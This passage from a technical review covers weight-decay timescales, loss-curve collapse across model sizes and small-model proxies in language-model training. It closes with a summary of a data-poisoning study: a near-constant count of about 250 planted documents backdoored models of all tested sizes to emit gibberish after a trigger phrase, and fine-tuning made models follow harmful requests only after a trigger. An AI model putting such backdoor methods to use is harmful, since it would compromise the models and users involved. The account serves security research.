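If a developer keeps the weight decay fixed and adjusts the learning rate instead, the law implies that the best learning rate falls roughly as D^(−0.48) for a given model and batch size. This exponent lies between the values of −1/3 and −0.56 that other researchers have used or measured for longer runs. Bergsma and colleagues prefer to adjust the decay because large learning rates made training unstable. Tuning either one can improve the loss only slightly. For a model with 111 million parameters and 200 tokens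 per parameter, the default settings gave a loss of 2.810, tuning the learning rate gave 2.808, and tuning the decay gave 2.805.

### Later evidence on the power law

Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, tuned the learning rate and weight decay together for runs of different lengths, using a 51-million-parameter model and four optimizers: AdamW, Muon, SOAP (which applies Adam in rotated coordinates) and ADANA (a relative of Adam whose momentum covers more steps as training goes on). In a single fit to all four, the best timescale was proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.527, the same exponent as in the AdamW study.

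This strongly supports the effect of run length, but testing the effect of model size N would require more than one size. The coefficient also differs from the one in the earlier formula. At 20 tokens per parameter, Everett and Qiu use a timescale of 0.125, while the formula gives 0.22, so a developer would still have to tune at least one small model.

A rival rule keeps the timescale constant. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple scale both the learning rate and the decay as √(B/D). The product of the two scales as B/D, which cancels the change in run length. They transferred settings from a model with 50 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens to one with about 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, and the larger model trained well. But tokens per parameter only fell from 32 to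 20, and the power law would change the timescale by less than 30% over that range. Their tests of longer runs at a fixed model size varied the learning rate, so they give little evidence about the best decay.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also finds that the best timescale is the same at different model sizes. Both rules predict this if the number of tokens per parameter is constant.

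One result favours the constant rule. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best weight decay for a 1-billion-parameter model was 0.6 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.1 at 140. If the learning rate and batch size were the same in both cases, the constant rule would put the second value at 0.09 and the power law would put it at 0.24. However, the paper compared only 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 at 140 tokens per parameter, so this is much weaker evidence than the joint sweeps of Everett and Qiu.

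### Decay that changes during a run

Using a single timescale assumes that the decay coefficient stays constant. Apte multiplied the coefficient by the ratio of the current learning rate to the peak learning rate, so that decay weakens towards the end of training. For a mixture-of-experts model with 932 million parameters trained with Muon, this reached the standard run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

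Most of this gain may come from a poorly chosen baseline. Apte's standard run had a peak learning rate of 0.0048 and a weight decay of 0.1, so its weight-decay timescale was about 2,100 steps, or 0.6% of training. At 600 tokens per parameter, the power law gives an optimum of about 3.7%. The comparison is rough because the law comes from AdamW and ordinary models, but it suggests the standard run's weight decay was several times too high.

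Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested this directly on much smaller models. With shared settings, the weakening decay was better by 0.035 bits per byte of text. After Xin tuned the learning rate and decay for each method, the advantage fell to 0.0026, though it was consistent across four random seeds. In a simpler comparison, the advantage grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 as model size increased eightfold. The largest model used only 15 million parameters per token, so the advantage could still matter at full scale.

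Xin kept the number of tokens per active parameter at 120 throughout, but the best product of learning rate and constant weight decay still rose from 0.19 to 0.33 times the value predicted by a law from Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 model. Extrapolating from the two smaller model sizes to the third would have overshot the best product by about 30%.

Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, present a more serious challenge to a single timescale. They trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter with no decay, with constant decay, or with strong decay during the first 10% of the run only. The timescales below follow from their learning rate of 0.01 and the best constant decay they tried:

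| Parameters | Best constant decay | Timescale | Loss, no decay | Loss, constant decay | Loss, early decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million | 0.05 | 0.63 | 3.3860 | 3.3768 | 3.3710 |
| 405 million | 0.02 | 0.62 | 3.0537 | 3.0462 | 3.0287 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.003 | 1.2 | 2.6754 | 2.6743 | 2.6506 |
| 3.4 billion | 0.001 | 1.5 | 2.4832 | 2.4843 | 2.4720 |

The power law predicts the same timescale in every row, but the best value more than doubles across the rows and is well above 0.22. Part of the gap from 0.22 comes from the schedule. The learning rate stayed at its peak for 90% of the run, so the same peak timescale meant nearly twice as much total decay. The change with model size is less certain than it looks, because constant decay hardly affected the loss of the two largest models and most settings used one random seed.

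Early decay did better than constant decay at all four model sizes. In the three smaller models, an equally strong period of decay starting 60% of the way through training gave a higher final loss than no decay. In the running-average view, early decay shrinks mainly the initial weights and the first updates, whereas late decay also shrinks most of what the model has learned so far. The total shrinkage is the same in both runs, but the averages are very different, so a single number cannot describe both.

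The benefit can take a long time to appear. In one run of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Arefin and colleagues applied a decay of 0.15 for the first 44% of training. When they removed it, the loss was 0.26 higher than without decay. The run caught up only after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.0275 lower.

The explanation involves the formal flaw in the running-average view. Muon's updates have a nearly fixed size, so they change smaller weights by a larger fraction, and these larger relative changes continued long after the decay had stopped. To test this explanation, the experimenters held the weight sizes of a smaller model fixed and copied only the relative step sizes from runs with and without early decay. This produced a similar difference in loss. The explanation doesn't account for why larger steps help after early decay but hurt after late decay.

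### Where the timescale does not apply

The algebra of the running average works for any optimizer that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update, including Muon and SOAP. It does not describe the original Adam with a penalty on large weights added to the loss, because Adam's normalization also rescales the penalty's gradient, so the weights do not all shrink by the same fraction. Optimizers that hold the size of the weights fixed, such as Hyperball, have no decay to calculate a timescale from. Bergsma and colleagues doubt that the running-average view extends to Shampoo, which rescales gradients using estimates of how their entries vary together.

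Even where the algebra holds, the rule for changing the decay with width depends on the optimizer. Zheng and colleagues derive different rules for two versions of Muon that scale their updates differently. The memory also depends on the software. Some programs apply the decay coefficient λ without multiplying it by the learning rate, which makes the memory 1/λ steps, or ten steps for a decay of 0.1.

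The timescale may hardly matter in short runs. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant benefit from any weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps on 1 billion tokens. Weight decay can matter more when data is repeated. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on at most 400 million unique tokens, and reports that large weight decay substantially lowered the loss of diffusion language models.

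The best timescale also depends on whether the model will be trained further. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on reasoning tasks. At 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. The best decay after fine-tuning was higher than the best decay for pretraining loss in four of their five groups of models, and equal to it in the fifth. Because higher decay shortens the timescale, a timescale chosen for its pretraining loss can be too long for a model that will be trained further.

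## Loss curves that coincide across model sizes

The quantities described so far mostly help a developer choose one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the weight decay. A stricter test of similarity is to hold several of these quantities fixed at once and compare loss curves over the whole of training. If the networks are similar, their rescaled curves should coincide, as Nikuradse's friction measurements did.

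The rescaling changes both axes. The horizontal axis becomes x, the fraction of the run completed. The vertical axis becomes

normalized loss = (loss at x − floor) / (final loss − floor)

The floor is the same constant for every model in the family, usually an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. If the floor is 1.8, a small model whose loss is 3.0 halfway through training and 2.4 at the end has a normalized loss of 2 at the halfway point. So does a larger model whose loss is 2.4 halfway through and 2.1 at the end. Every curve ends at 1 by definition, and the curves collapse if they also match before the end.

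### Small transformers and simple networks

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict the next token in either the pixels of small greyscale images or chess games in written notation. They also trained seven-layer fully connected networks on a synthetic regression task. Within each family, they varied the width, followed muP, and trained each model for roughly the compute-optimal time for its size.

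Qiu and colleagues then compared two kinds of variation. The collapse deviation is the relative spread of the normalized curves across model sizes and random seeds. The noise floor is the relative spread of the loss (minus its floor) across seeds at a single size. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal for most of the run. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the collapse deviation fell below the noise floor, in some cases for the whole second half of training. They call this supercollapse.

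A small change in how the number of training tokens scales with model size was enough to break the match. For chess, the best number of tokens was estimated to grow as the number of parameters to the power 1.02. Raising the exponent to 1.2 gives the largest model in an eightfold range of sizes about 12 times as many tokens as the smallest, instead of about 8 times. With this exponent, the normalized curves of the larger models shifted downwards and no longer matched the others.

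The loss curves of the fully connected networks also stopped coinciding when every width used the same learning rate instead of following muP. This happened even among smaller networks whose final losses were virtually identical with and without muP. Comparing the shapes of the curves can therefore detect inconsistent scaling that is not visible in the final loss.

Qiu and colleagues varied depth only in a side experiment on chess. The curves matched fairly well but with a small shift, and they are unsure whether the shift would disappear in larger models.

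### Why the curves coincide

The explanation starts from a loss law of the Chinchilla type. With t for the number of tokens processed so far, and units that make both coefficients equal to 1, the law is

loss = L₀ + t^(−μ) + N^(−ν)

With a constant learning rate, each point in a run can count as the end of a shorter run, so the law describes the whole curve. If training stops after D tokens, the best number for a model of size N, the balance condition is

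μ × D^(−μ) = ν × N^(−ν)

Writing r for ν/μ, the data term at the end of the run is r × N^(−ν). After a fraction x of the run it is x^(−μ) times as large. Subtracting L₀ and dividing by the final value gives

normalized loss = (r × x^(−μ) × N^(−ν) + N^(−ν)) / (r × N^(−ν) + N^(−ν)) = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The model size N cancels, so models of every size follow the same curve. The ratio r measures the balance between the data term and the size term.

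Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of that law gives a numerical example. The table compares models with 100 million and 10 billion parameters, each trained on its best number of tokens:

| | After 10% of the run | After 50% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 100 million parameters | 4.37 | 3.59 | 3.37 |
| Loss, 10 billion parameters | 2.33 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Normalized loss, both models | 1.64 | 1.14 | 1 |
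| Loss/final loss, 100 million parameters | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Loss/final loss, 10 billion parameters | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1 |

The normalized curves agree exactly, even though the losses are far apart. They no longer agree in the last two rows, which leave out the floor.

Qiu and colleagues prove that multiplying every model's run length by the same constant preserves the collapse and only changes the shape of the shared curve, so the cancellation does not require the best run length. But the run length must grow with model size at the right rate, which is a fixed number of tokens per parameter if the two exponents of the law are equal. In the molecular models of Xu and colleagues, the exponents are very unequal, so a fixed number of tokens per parameter should not produce a collapse.

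### What a decaying learning rate adds

A simple sum of power laws does not fit runs whose learning rate decays, because the loss drops faster as the updates become less noisy. Qiu and colleagues model this with an approximation for quadratic losses:

loss ≈ noise-free loss + ¼ × learning rate × gradient variance

Here gradient variance means the variance of the whole-batch gradient after Adam's rescaling. In the experiments, this variance at any given fraction of the run was roughly proportional to the loss minus its floor, with about the same constant at every model size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies the loss minus its floor by a factor that depends on x but not on model size, so the curves all change shape in the same way and still coincide.

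The approximation predicted the loss under several schedules, model sizes and run lengths. The best-fitting coefficient was 0.21 for the transformers and 0.26 for the fully connected networks, close to the theoretical ¼. The approximation is only a partial explanation, because it leaves out the learning rate's effect on the curvature that training settles into, and including a smaller term from the same theory sometimes made the predictions worse.

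Supercollapse also occurs because Qiu and colleagues divide each curve by the final loss of the same run. A run whose loss is high by chance midway through training tends to end with a high loss too, so the division cancels much of this random variation. The noise that accumulates between that point and the end remains, but a falling learning rate reduces it.

Qiu and colleagues do not apply the same correction to the noise floor. If they had divided by the average final loss over all seeds, the deviation would have been about as large as the noise. So supercollapse does not mean that a small and a large network are more alike than two runs of the same network.

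### Matching three quantities in language models

Qiu and colleagues used Adam without weight decay, and mostly changed only the width. Developers of large language models usually change the depth, batch size and weight decay as well. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the loss curves still coincide when these also change. They analyzed about 600 curves from models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, trained with muP and AdamW. They concluded that the curves coincide only if tokens per parameter, the weight-decay timescale and the shape of the learning-rate schedule are the same at every size.

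The evidence for the timescale comes from models with 610 million parameters, trained on 80 tokens per parameter. The experimenters changed the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size while keeping the other two fixed. Runs with equal timescales had very similar loss curves, whichever setting had changed. One would expect this if the three settings affect the shape of the curve mainly through one dimensionless group.

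When the learning rate decayed to zero, a longer timescale made the normalized loss fall more at the start and less at the end. With a constant learning rate, the effect was reversed. Bergsma and colleagues explain the constant case with a one-parameter quadratic model. In this model, a short timescale quickly removes the influence of the initial weights but averages over fewer updates, which leaves more noise in the final weights.

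The number of tokens per parameter changes the shape too. If both exponents of the Chinchilla law equal a, and a family trains on v times the best number of tokens per parameter, the normalized loss at a constant learning rate is

(1 + v^(−a) × x^(−a)) / (1 + v^(−a))

With an exponent of 0.35 and an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, the normalized loss a tenth of the way through training is 1.62 for models trained at the optimum. It is 1.37 for models trained on 234 tokens per parameter, because they make more of their progress early. At 20 tokens per parameter and similar timescales, the loss curves of models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters roughly coincided, although the largest run used about 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

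Bergsma and colleagues then used these rules to train the Celerity family, which has five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They used CompleteP and set the weight decay so that the timescale followed the power law from *Power Lines*. The models belong to three groups:

| Tokens per parameter | Training tokens, largest model | Agreement between sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78 billion | Small differences early in training |
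| 80 | 310 billion | Close |
| 234 | 909 billion | Larger models diverge late in training |

Bergsma and colleagues attribute the early differences at 20 tokens per parameter to warmup. Warmup lasted at most 375 million tokens, which is 7% of the run for the smallest model but 0.5% for the largest, so the schedules differed slightly in shape.

At 234 tokens per parameter, the curves diverged late in training. The larger models improved more than expected on their training data, but their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. They may have memorized more of any repeated passages, though the experiments do not establish the cause. At 80 tokens per parameter, the loss curves of four model sizes on a fixed set of held-out text also collapsed onto one curve, except at the first few checkpoints.

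The loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse. Each model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so tokens per parameter fell from 286 for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) to 29 for the largest (70 billion). The timescale also varied across the models. The mismatch fits the account of Bergsma and colleagues, but tokens per parameter and the timescale changed together, so the curves do not show how much each contributed.

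The conditions that Bergsma and colleagues give for collapse require the quantities to match across sizes, but not to be optimal. A model family that is equally far from the optimum at every size can therefore collapse too. Celerity's curves matched most closely at 80 tokens per parameter, about four times the usual estimate of the compute-optimal number. Bergsma and colleagues go too far in calling collapse a signature of compute-efficient training.

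Celerity performed well for its compute. The 1.8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.0% on seven common tests, close to the 62.1% of Cerebras's earlier BTLM, with about 42% as much training compute. Some of this performance came from the choice of data. When Bergsma and colleagues trained the 900-million-parameter model on a general dataset instead of one rich in educational text, its average fell from 54.2% to 52.0%.

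### Finding faults and stopping early

Developers can compare a large run with the shared curve while the run is still in progress. Its final loss is not yet known, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the value that best aligns the run between 25% and 50% of training with the smallest model's curve. This fitting produces some of the agreement within that range, but later departures from the curve are informative.

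In the first attempt to train the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model on 234 tokens per parameter, the smoothed training loss began to rise visibly only after 90% of the run. Comparing its loss curve with the 500-million-parameter model's showed that the problem had started at about 60%, some 130 billion tokens earlier, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers.

The developers then tested different batch sizes and traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. The error occurred only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes. They fixed it and restarted from a point before the divergence, and the new run followed the reference curve closely. The method was useful in practice here, and its usefulness does not depend on the small and large models being alike in any other way.

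The shared curve can also save compute in tuning. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the shape of the curve to models with 111 million parameters, then used it to project the final loss of larger, partly trained models. The projections identified a nearly optimal weight decay after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller one.

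Comparing batch sizes is simpler if the timescale stays fixed. With a fixed weight decay, each batch size has a different timescale and the loss curves cross during training. When the experimenters adjusted the decay to keep the timescale the same, the curves stayed in order, so the best batch size could be picked after about a quarter of the run. Loss spikes can still make projections inaccurate. With a very large batch, the early part of the 1.7-billion-parameter run was so noisy that the projected final loss was far from the actual value.

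### Which floor to subtract

The two main studies of collapse normalize the loss differently. Qiu and colleagues subtract a floor fitted to each family's final losses. On the image data, they found that using a floor far from the fitted value broke the match between curves. Bergsma and colleagues divide by the final training loss without subtracting anything, and report that this consistently gave the best alignment.

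This is a problem for the theory, because N cancels only if the floor is L₀. In the numerical example, dividing by the whole loss gives 1.30 for the small model and 1.09 for the large one a tenth of the way through training. Bergsma and colleagues also derive the effect of tokens per parameter from the loss minus its floor, and leave the discrepancy to future work.

Part of the answer may be that dividing by the whole loss is a less demanding test. In the example, the two models differ by only about 4% halfway through the run, and the difference then shrinks to zero. Such curves could look close on a plot that also shows the steep fall at the start of training. But the example assumes a constant learning rate, so it does not exactly describe the runs in *Scaling with Collapse*.

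Subtracting a floor requires estimating it, which is difficult. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the uncertainty in a fitted floor is tied to the uncertainty in the slope and size of the power law. The uncertainty in the floor matters more for better models, whose losses are closer to it. If the estimated floor in the example were 0.05 too high, the normalized loss after 10% of training would be 1.67 for the small model and 1.77 for the large one, even though the true curves coincide.

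Liu and Gore make a third choice, fitting a separate floor for each of the Pythia language models. Each floor includes the loss due to the model's limited size. Subtracting it leaves only the part of the loss that falls with training time, and this part followed nearly the same power law in every model. The match supports their view that training time has the same effect at all sizes. But fitting a separate constant for each model makes agreement easier to achieve, and they left out early measurements that did not follow the power law.

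### Images, experts and other optimizers

Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Abra*, repeated the test on text-to-image diffusion models. They plotted the loss curves of six models from a family of 60 million to 2 billion parameters, trained with a constant learning rate on up to 200 image tokens per parameter. They also trained the three smallest models, with up to 250 million parameters, using four random seeds each. After about 15% of training, the deviation between these three sizes was no larger than the noise between seeds.

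This extends collapse to a different kind of data and a different loss. The training loss of diffusion models is very noisy, though, so the noise can more easily hide differences between sizes. Chickering and colleagues also infer from the collapse that the models are compute-optimal or nearly so. This does not follow, because the curves would also collapse if every model were trained for the same multiple of its best run length.

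There is less evidence for mixture-of-experts models. Bergsma and colleagues replaced parts of their 111-million-parameter model with 1 to 32 experts, with each token using one expert. The curves were similar, but they fell slightly earlier and flattened more with fewer experts. This fits the effect of tokens per parameter, because each expert sees fewer tokens when there are more experts. The experiment did not vary the size of the underlying model.

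In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same number of tokens. The loss curves coincided early in training and then separated, with the larger models reaching a lower loss. Noci and colleagues found something similar when they widened networks under muP. The separation is consistent with collapse because the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. For the curves to match throughout training, run length has to grow with model size.

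A looser regularity holds across both types of model. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits whole loss curves with a formula that includes model size. The average error was below 2% for ordinary models and for mixture-of-experts models with 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters. That error is too large to rule out the subtle changes in shape that Qiu and colleagues detected.

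Bergsma and colleagues expect the weight-decay timescale to play the same role for other optimizers that apply weight decay separately from the gradient update, but they tested only AdamW. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers several optimizers, but it compares schedules instead of model sizes. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, runs with rising, falling and constant learning rates had nearly the same loss throughout when their effective learning rates matched, with an average difference of 0.002. This suggests that experimenters could also hold the effective learning rate fixed, but the result does not show whether doing so would make loss curves coincide across model sizes.

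### A common course, but unequal models

Normalization removes the number that best distinguishes a large model from a small one, which is the final loss above the floor. In the numerical example, this is 1.55 for the model with 100 million parameters and 0.31 for the model with 10 billion. Dividing each curve by its own final value turns both numbers into 1. The collapse therefore shows that the models made the same relative progress at each stage, but not how good they became.

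In *Abra*, Chickering and colleagues excluded the 60-million-parameter model from their scaling law as a clear outlier, since its final loss did not fit the trend of the larger models. Its normalized loss curve still agreed with those of two larger models to within the noise, because the normalization had removed that difference.

Curves can also roughly coincide when models differ in much more than size. Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity models with their earlier models at 20 tokens per parameter and similar timescales. The normalized curves matched loosely, even though the two sets had different training data, vocabularies and activation functions, and Celerity's context was four times as long. Such a match therefore does not show that two models learned the same things, or even that they were trained on similar text.

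*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) finds a related collapse in a simple mathematical model that learns from random features. Rescaling the loss and the ratio of data to parameters by suitable powers puts the results for many model and dataset sizes on one curve. Each point on the curve is the loss for one combination of model and dataset size, rather than a step in a single training run. But this result too shows that a loss law of the right form is enough to produce a collapse, whatever the mechanism behind the law.

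Collapse is still a nontrivial result, because the power laws are a finding about networks and the curves coincide only if run length, learning rate and weight decay change with size in the right way. For a developer, a matching curve is good evidence that a larger run is following the same course as the smaller ones. The tests of matched families described here stop at 3.9 billion parameters, so relying on a matching curve for much larger models is still an extrapolation.

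A researcher who wants to use a small model in place of a large one needs more than normalized loss curves that coincide. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of data have similar capabilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes or architectures differ. If so, much of the difference between a small model and a large one lies in the final loss, which the normalization divides out.

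## Whether matched models behave alike

Two models can have the same ratios of tokens to parameters and width to depth, the same weight-decay timescale and the same normalized loss curve, and still differ in many other ways. Both terms of a ratio can grow while the ratio stays fixed, and different quantities grow at different rates.

### What changes in a matched family

Suppose a developer makes a model with 100 million parameters 100 times as large. The developer keeps 20 tokens per parameter, a width of 50 times the depth, and the same ratio of batch size to critical batch size. The number of parameters is about 12 × width² × depth, so width and depth each grow by the cube root of 100. If the critical batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.47, the two models compare as follows:

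| Quantity | Small model | Large model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 10 billion | 100 |
| Training tokens | 2 billion | 200 billion | 100 |
| Width | 750 | 3,470 | 4.6 |
| Layers | 15 | 69 | 4.6 |
| Batch size (tokens) | 250,000 | 2.2 million | 8.7 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 92,000 | 11.5 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 128,000 | 128,000 | 1 |
| Context length (tokens) | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |
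| Appearances of a fact found once per 100 million tokens | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Final loss, by Besiroglu and colleagues' law | 3.44 | 2.13 | 0.62 |

When two rows have different factors, the ratio of their quantities is a dimensionless number that the developer has not matched. For example, the vocabulary is about 170 times the width in the small model and 37 times in the large one. Some of these ratios probably matter very little, but the developer cannot tell which from the matching procedure.

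The difference shown in the row about facts probably makes the models behave differently. A fact makes up the same share of the text in both runs, but the large model sees it 100 times as often. *Physics of Language Models* found that networks store about twice as much knowledge per parameter when they see each fact 1,000 times instead of 100. The large model may therefore know a fact well that the small model barely picks up. Making the fact 100 times rarer in the large model's data would equalize the number of appearances, but the models would then train on different kinds of text.

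### Features and predictions at different widths

The best evidence that matched models are alike in more than their loss comes from networks that differ only in width. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and transformers under muP, mostly without repeating any data. Besides the loss, they recorded each network's score for the correct answer on individual test examples. They also compared the distribution of values inside each layer and, in transformers, the attention matrices, which show how much each token draws on the others.

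Early in training, wide networks agreed on all of these, but how long they agreed depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, networks of width 128 behaved almost like infinitely wide ones for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, networks of width near 512 came close for four passes. A transformer trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000 to come close for one pass.

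The width needed for agreement therefore grows with the length of training. Narrow networks follow wide ones for a while and then fall behind. Noci and colleagues saw the same pattern in the loss.

Random variation explains only part of the difference between narrow and wide networks. Networks with different random initial weights make somewhat different predictions, and this variation shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Vyas and colleagues removed it by averaging the outputs of many narrow networks, but the average still did worse than one wide network. The remaining gap, which they call the bias of narrower width, was much larger than the random variation and increased with task difficulty.

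Repeating the data also weakened the agreement. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 images, performance on new images settled towards a common value as the models got wider, but the loss on the training images did not, even at the largest widths.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives an intuitive reason to expect networks of different widths to agree under muP. Each hidden unit's weights behave like a random draw from a distribution that shifts during training but does not depend on width, and a wider network contains more draws. With standard scaling, networks of different widths differ greatly from the start. The argument applies to networks at the same point in training, so it does not cover a small network after 8,000 steps and a large one after 92,000.

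Individual networks can also differ greatly even when they agree on average. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), networks trained with muP for up to 10 steps stayed closer to their infinite-width limit than networks with other scaling rules. But the distance varied greatly across 100 random seeds, so some small networks may be much poorer substitutes for a large network than others.

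### Broad agreement, local disagreement

Language models of different sizes usually differ in depth and training length too. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports that features, meaning patterns of internal activity that each correspond to one concept, remain similar across language models that differ fourfold in size.

However, a single similarity score can be misleading. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models, from older ones such as GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each model, the study measured the distance between the internal representations of every pair of sentences and ranked the pairs by distance. It then correlated the rankings of different models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

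On ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It was about 0.31 when only sentences among each other's nearest 20% of neighbours were included, and about 0.10 with the nearest 0.5%. Models may agree that a sentence about cooking is far from one about tax law, but disagree about which of many cooking sentences are closest in meaning.

The method does not always produce this result. In a simulated example, it gave 1.00 for near neighbours and 0.14 overall. But noise distorts small distances more easily, which may explain part of the drop. The models also agreed less about sentences that all had the same grammatical form (0.33) than about a varied set (0.48).

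The 16 models differ in data, design and training objective, so a matched family would presumably agree more closely. Wu and Khosla also report that Gröger and colleagues, after correcting for the effects of width and of choosing which layers to compare, found that overall similarity hardly rose with scale, while agreement about near neighbours still rose. This suggests that model size matters more for fine distinctions than for the broad layout of concepts. Someone who finds a broad concept in a small model can reasonably look for it in a large one, but has less reason to expect a distinction between closely related meanings to carry over.

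### Reproducing instabilities in small models

Matching the right quantity can reproduce a large model's behaviour in another model, even if the two are otherwise very different. Some large transformers fail during training because their attention logits, the scores that determine how much each token draws on every other token, grow very large. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so almost all the attention goes to a single token and learning breaks down. Researchers at Google had this problem with a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer.

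In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced a large model's training failure in small models by raising the learning rate. The large model's remedy, normalizing the query and key vectors that produce the attention scores, worked equally well in the small ones. With this normalization, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

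"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" used smaller models to predict a failure in a larger one. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. A curve fitted to the largest logit against model size predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that value at a learning rate of 0.01. When trained at that rate without qk-layernorm, which normalizes the queries and keys, the model diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted one.

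An experiment supports the view that the logits cause the damage. When Wortsman and colleagues forced the logits of a network with 10 million parameters to be large, the loss began to worsen at logits of about 1,000. At 10,000, the network did worse than a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone.

The attention logit is dimensionless, as anything inside an exponential must be under Kim and colleagues' rules. It works much like a Reynolds number here, because networks of very different sizes break down at a similar value. Tokens per parameter mattered much less. The standard run used about 13 billion tokens at every size, or about 1,300 per parameter for a model with 10 million parameters and 2.7 for one with 4.8 billion. But the logit, like sharpness, is a result of training, so the experimenters had to measure how it changed with size before they could make a prediction.

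They found another problem with the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. This constant has the units of a gradient, so its effect depends on its ratio to the typical gradient. Gradients shrank as models grew and as the learning rate rose, so a constant that is harmless in a small model can be too large for a bigger one. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, gradients became about as small as the constant, which made the updates too small. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

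These successes concern slow divergence, and Wortsman and colleagues did not study sudden spikes in the loss. Raising a small model's learning rate brings one quantity to the value that a large model would reach and reproduces the failure that depends on it, but it does not make the small model resemble the large one in general.

### Are large models harder to tune?

Wortsman and colleagues also measured how much the final loss, averaged over learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, exceeded the loss at the best learning rate. This gap grew with model size, and faster with depth than with width. muP kept the best learning rate constant across model sizes but did not reduce the gap.

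*Small-Scale Experiments* comes to the opposite conclusion. Among randomly drawn settings, the share that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. Runs that fail at very high learning rates strongly affect an average penalty, but they don't affect the number of runs close to the optimum. The experiments also scaled differently. *Small-Scale Experiments* increased the data along with the parameters, whereas Wortsman and colleagues kept the run length fixed.

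Small models are hard to tune, which complicates comparisons across sizes. The experimenters saw no scaling law when they tried 4 random settings at each size, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. If a researcher tries only a few settings for a small model, part of its difference from a large model may come from poor settings rather than size.

### A count instead of a fraction

In security research on data poisoning, the obvious ratio, the percentage of training data the attacker controls, was the wrong one. The attacker plants documents in a model's training data to make it misbehave later, for example whenever a certain phrase appears. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If the percentage mattered, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more.

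Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and trained three copies of each combination of model size and document count with different random seeds.

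The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The attack also became effective at similar points in training across model sizes, especially with 500 planted documents, where the ranges for all the models overlapped. The documents were spread evenly over each run, so at any fraction of training all the models had seen the same number of them. The results for different sizes nearly coincide when plotted against the number of planted documents seen.

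To separate the count from the fraction, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, which made little difference. They got similar results when they fine-tuned existing models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to follow harmful requests only after a trigger.

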